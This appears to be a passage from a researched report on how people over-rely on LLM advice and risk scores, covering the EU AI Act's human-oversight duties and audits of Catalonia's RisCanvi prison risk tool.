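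Doctors also relied more on a language model's advice when it carried another signal of reliability, a supporting citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model. With a supporting citation, the share of correct advice they adopted rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have seen support because the advice had already convinced them.

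Displays of uncertainty can encourage misplaced trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made users agree with the model more, without making them better at finding its errors. A more structured display led users to click fewer links and search the web less.

### A percentage without a validation sample

When a chatbot describes its confidence in words, those words have almost the same problems as "high risk", and a number solves them only if the reader knows what it measures. The PSA figure of 37% for a score of 4, for example, is based on missed court dates among 1,200 New Mexico defendants. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether a court will exclude her client's confession, and it answers "likely, 85% confident". The figure might mean that courts exclude 85% of such confessions, or that the chatbot's summary of the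 law is probably correct. Either way, she is unlikely to find a record of how often the chatbot was right about earlier confessions.

Test results on other questions are a poor substitute, since the same models were overconfident on logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. Court instruments also lose accuracy when a new county adopts them, but their weights stay fixed while researchers check them, whereas a company can replace a chatbot's model at any time. The wording of a question also matters. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, an anxious question or a more serious illness changed the number a chatbot gave for a word in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

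The evidence that judges seldom over-rely on scores applies less well to language models. A PSA score summarises facts that are mostly in the judge's file already, so she has little reason to change her first opinion. A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis she had not considered, with reasons and references. The 46 physicians often accepted such advice when it was wrong.

A hospital could create the missing validation sample by keeping the model and the form of the question the same and recording whether each diagnosis turns out to be right. If 300 of 400 diagnoses with a stated confidence of 90% were right, its doctors could read "90%" as about 75%. But this correction helps doctors choose which diagnoses to check only if the model is right more often when it states a higher figure. In the primary care clinic, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, so the correction would turn every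 stated percentage into roughly the same number.

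## The European Union's duty of human oversight and the RisCanvi prison scores

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require authorities that use certain AI systems to put people in charge who can interpret the output correctly and know when to reject it. RisCanvi, a risk assessment instrument that prisons in the Spanish region of Catalonia have used since 2009, is a good case for examining what authorities would need to do to meet this requirement for risk scores.

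### What the Act bans and what it regulates

Article 5 bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating a person by automated processing of personal data. Police could not, for example, use AI to pick out likely burglars from their debts, nationality and number of children alone. The ban has applied since February 2025.

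Tools that also rely on facts about past crimes are usually legal but "high-risk" under the AI Act. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess whether someone will reoffend, and the Act counts bodies that carry out criminal sentences among those authorities. The annex separately lists tools that help judges interpret facts and law. RisCanvi uses criminal records and conduct in prison, among other facts. Singh and Castillo (2026) classify it as high-risk in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*.

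Under Article 14, the design of a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do several things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- "correctly interpret" the output
- disregard or override it

Article 26 adds that the body using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how to measure whether overseers interpret the system's output correctly, or how often they must get it right. It leaves technical detail to European standards, and developers who follow those standards are presumed to comply.

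These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the 2027 date.

Older systems may have more time to comply. According to a law firm's summary, COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a high-risk system already on the market must comply only if its design changes substantially after the relevant date, and the law does not define "substantial". The 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems used by public authorities. Until then, a prison service could put off the duties by keeping an outdated model, which gives it an incentive not to update.

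### From 43 answers to a label

Prison staff fill in RisCanvi from records and interviews. The short version has 10 items and rates a prisoner's risk as low or high. The full version has 43 items and adds a medium rating. Each prisoner gets separate ratings for five events: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, any reoffending after release, and violent reoffending.

Staff should repeat the assessment every six months but often don't. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

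A team that includes psychologists, social workers and lawyers reviews the ratings and can change them. A judge deciding on parole then receives the team's report, part of which comes from the algorithm (Pascual 2021, in *El País*). Both the team and the judge therefore have to interpret the same ratings. The Act lets the authority choose its overseers, so the authority might train the team but not the judge.

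The Catalan Justice Department gave the audit firm Dribia access to its data and code. According to Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the score for violent reoffending is a sum of points that experts chose in 2010, while the score for any reoffending uses logistic regression. The Act's introductory text says its definition of AI should not cover systems that follow rules written solely by people, so a court might decide that the Act covers only one of these scores, even though a judge reading a RisCanvi report has to interpret both.

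Dribia also found that the code had little documentation and that any change depended on one outside consultant. The short version of the tool predicts whether a prisoner will break the terms of his sentence. The documents gave a cut-off of 3.20 for this rating, but the code used 0.97. Even an overseer who had studied the documents would have been wrong about how the tool worked. With the cut-off in the code, the tool rated none of the prisoners who went on to break the terms as high risk.

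### What "high" has meant

RisCanvi records a label without a probability, so nobody can check its calibration in the strict sense, but the observed rate for each label is still informative. Dribia applied the current algorithms to people released in 2015 and checked what they had done by 2020. The figures below are for the full version and follow from the error rates and overall accuracy that Dribia published.

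| Event after release | Share rated high | Rate among those rated high | Rate among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to prison for a violent crime | 11% | 18% | 6% |
| Any return to prison or new community sentence | 10% | 59% | 29% |

In this small sample of 2,251 people, a "high" rating meant a 59% rate for one event and an 18% rate for the other, a return to prison for violence. A judge who takes a high rating for violence to mean "more likely than not" has therefore misread it. The rating is still informative, because people rated high returned to prison for violence at three times the rate of everyone else.

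Prison professionals seem to use the word "high" differently from RisCanvi. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) held discussions with six people working with the Justice Department and four criminology students. The participants considered a reoffending risk above 30% high. If they assume that RisCanvi's "high" label means the same, they will overestimate the risk of violence. They also thought extremely low risks were unlikely in practice, since almost anyone can commit a crime. Ten people are too few to show how common these views are among staff.

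The lower ratings are easy to misread too. Singh and Castillo examined 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it. RisCanvi had failed to flag 84% of those who returned, largely because it flagged only about 8% of the whole group, by their figures. Among the people it did not flag, about 27% returned, only slightly below the 29% for the whole group. An overseer who understands the tool's limits would therefore treat the absence of a high rating as weak evidence that a person will not return to prison.

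An outside audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, combined interviews with public data. It found that professionals often didn't fully understand how RisCanvi works, and concluded that the tool was not reliable or fair enough. RisCanvi's designer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, the year of the data Eticas analysed. His objection gives reason to doubt the audit's statistics, but it doesn't address the interview findings about professionals' understanding of the tool.

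### Why staff rarely change the rating

Staff can reject the algorithm's rating, but their own evaluations seem to match it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. American judges override pretrial recommendations far more often. The agreement in Catalonia could mean that staff defer to the algorithm, or that they would have reached the same conclusions without it.

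The same override rate can reflect different levels of deference to the algorithm. Suppose that staff change 5% of its ratings. If they would have chosen the same rating on their own in 93% of cases, they deferred to the algorithm in only 2%. If they would have chosen the same rating in 70%, they deferred in 25%.

Some agreement is also inevitable when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each labeled a random 11% of prisoners high-risk and the rest not, their labels would match for about 80% of prisoners.

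Portela and colleagues' discussions with professionals suggest a third explanation. The professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a higher answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches what they think appropriate. A psychologist who does this has overruled the instrument, but the records show that she agreed with it. She may be right about the prisoner, but a judge might treat the score and her opinion as two independent pieces of evidence when both come from her.

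Portela and colleagues asked 541 online participants and 68 people with relevant training to estimate the risk of reoffending in 11 cases adapted from real records. Most participants then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Those with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for the online participants and 13% for data scientists. The trained participants' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71, so following the algorithm helped them overall. Deferring to an algorithm is automation bias only when other evidence should have outweighed its estimate.

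Automation bias can make decisions more lenient. Castillo, who worked on both studies, writes elsewhere that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If so, staff who defer to it will lower their estimate of a prisoner's risk more often than they raise it, and the more likely error is to overlook someone dangerous.

Judges and prosecutors may weigh the score differently. The professionals in the discussions worried that judges would prefer the algorithm's result to their reports. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in which prison teams lowered a high rating and gave reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose release. In such cases the team did what Article 14 requires of an overseer, but the original score still had influence.

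### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules like Article 14 rely on an ability that people have not been shown to have. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the available experiments that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that promising human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who failed to catch the problem when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to prove that its form of oversight works.

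Several results support him. The Wisconsin court's written warning about COMPAS did not change lay people's bail decisions, and judges who passed a comprehension test on an explanation still misread it when deciding cases. Like the warning, awareness of automation bias doesn't help a psychologist identify the wrong scores. Time is another obstacle. In a university news item, Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he says that overseers often have "a tight schedule" and many cases to review.

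Defenders of oversight can reply that the experiments tested people with poor tools and little practice. A report could print the rate for each event, which nobody could work out from the word "high". Dribia recommends a new model that would show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's score, which might help staff notice a wrong entry. Some overseers already do better than Green's argument suggests. The child welfare hotline workers in an earlier study were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

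This reply is plausible, but it needs testing for each tool and each group of users. During the Catalan experiment, participants' estimates moved closer to the algorithm's from case to case. They may have learned to anticipate its estimates without learning when to reject them. Staff also have to be retrained when the model changes. Singh and Castillo's proposed replacement would flag about 40% of prisoners instead of 8%, so staff used to treating a high rating as exceptional would have to adjust.

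Better displays and training do not answer Green's second objection, since even a well-informed overseer can be blamed for a weak instrument. Some problems are easier to fix in the instrument itself. Singh and Castillo built 78 models with similar accuracy and found that, for about three in ten people, at least one model disagreed with the others. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, because the doubt should count in the prisoner's favour. This method misses some additional reoffenders but produces fewer false alarms, and it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance.

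### What would show compliance

A prison service could produce manuals, certificates and an override button without knowing whether its staff can use them. Testing what staff do with the scores would provide better evidence.

| Duty | Evidence on paper | Evidence from performance |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A manual | Staff know that most people who reoffend did not have a high rating |
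| Interpret the output | A training certificate | Given a realistic report, staff and judges can state roughly how often people with that label reoffend |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A written warning | In a random sample of cases, staff record their own rating before seeing the algorithm's, and auditors check when they give way |
| Disregard the output | An override button | Staff reject wrong scores more often than correct ones |

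The last test requires cases where the examiner knows the score is wrong, for example because someone deliberately entered another prisoner's record. Suppose two psychologists each review 100 training cases, 20 of which have a wrong score.

| | Wrong scores rejected | Correct scores rejected | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychologist | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Second psychologist | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 23% |

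Their override rates are nearly the same, but only the second can tell right scores from wrong ones. The first rejects a quarter of the scores whether they are right or wrong.

Real overrides also need checking. If the team lowers some prisoners from high to medium, the prison service can later compare their reoffending with that of prisoners who kept a high rating. Selective labels are a smaller problem here than in bail courts, because nearly every prisoner is eventually released. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a lower rating can lead to earlier release or different treatment. Collecting the outcomes by hand is slow, but Singh and Castillo have written a program that automatically applies Catalonia's legal definition of reoffending, and have used it on more than 17,500 releases.
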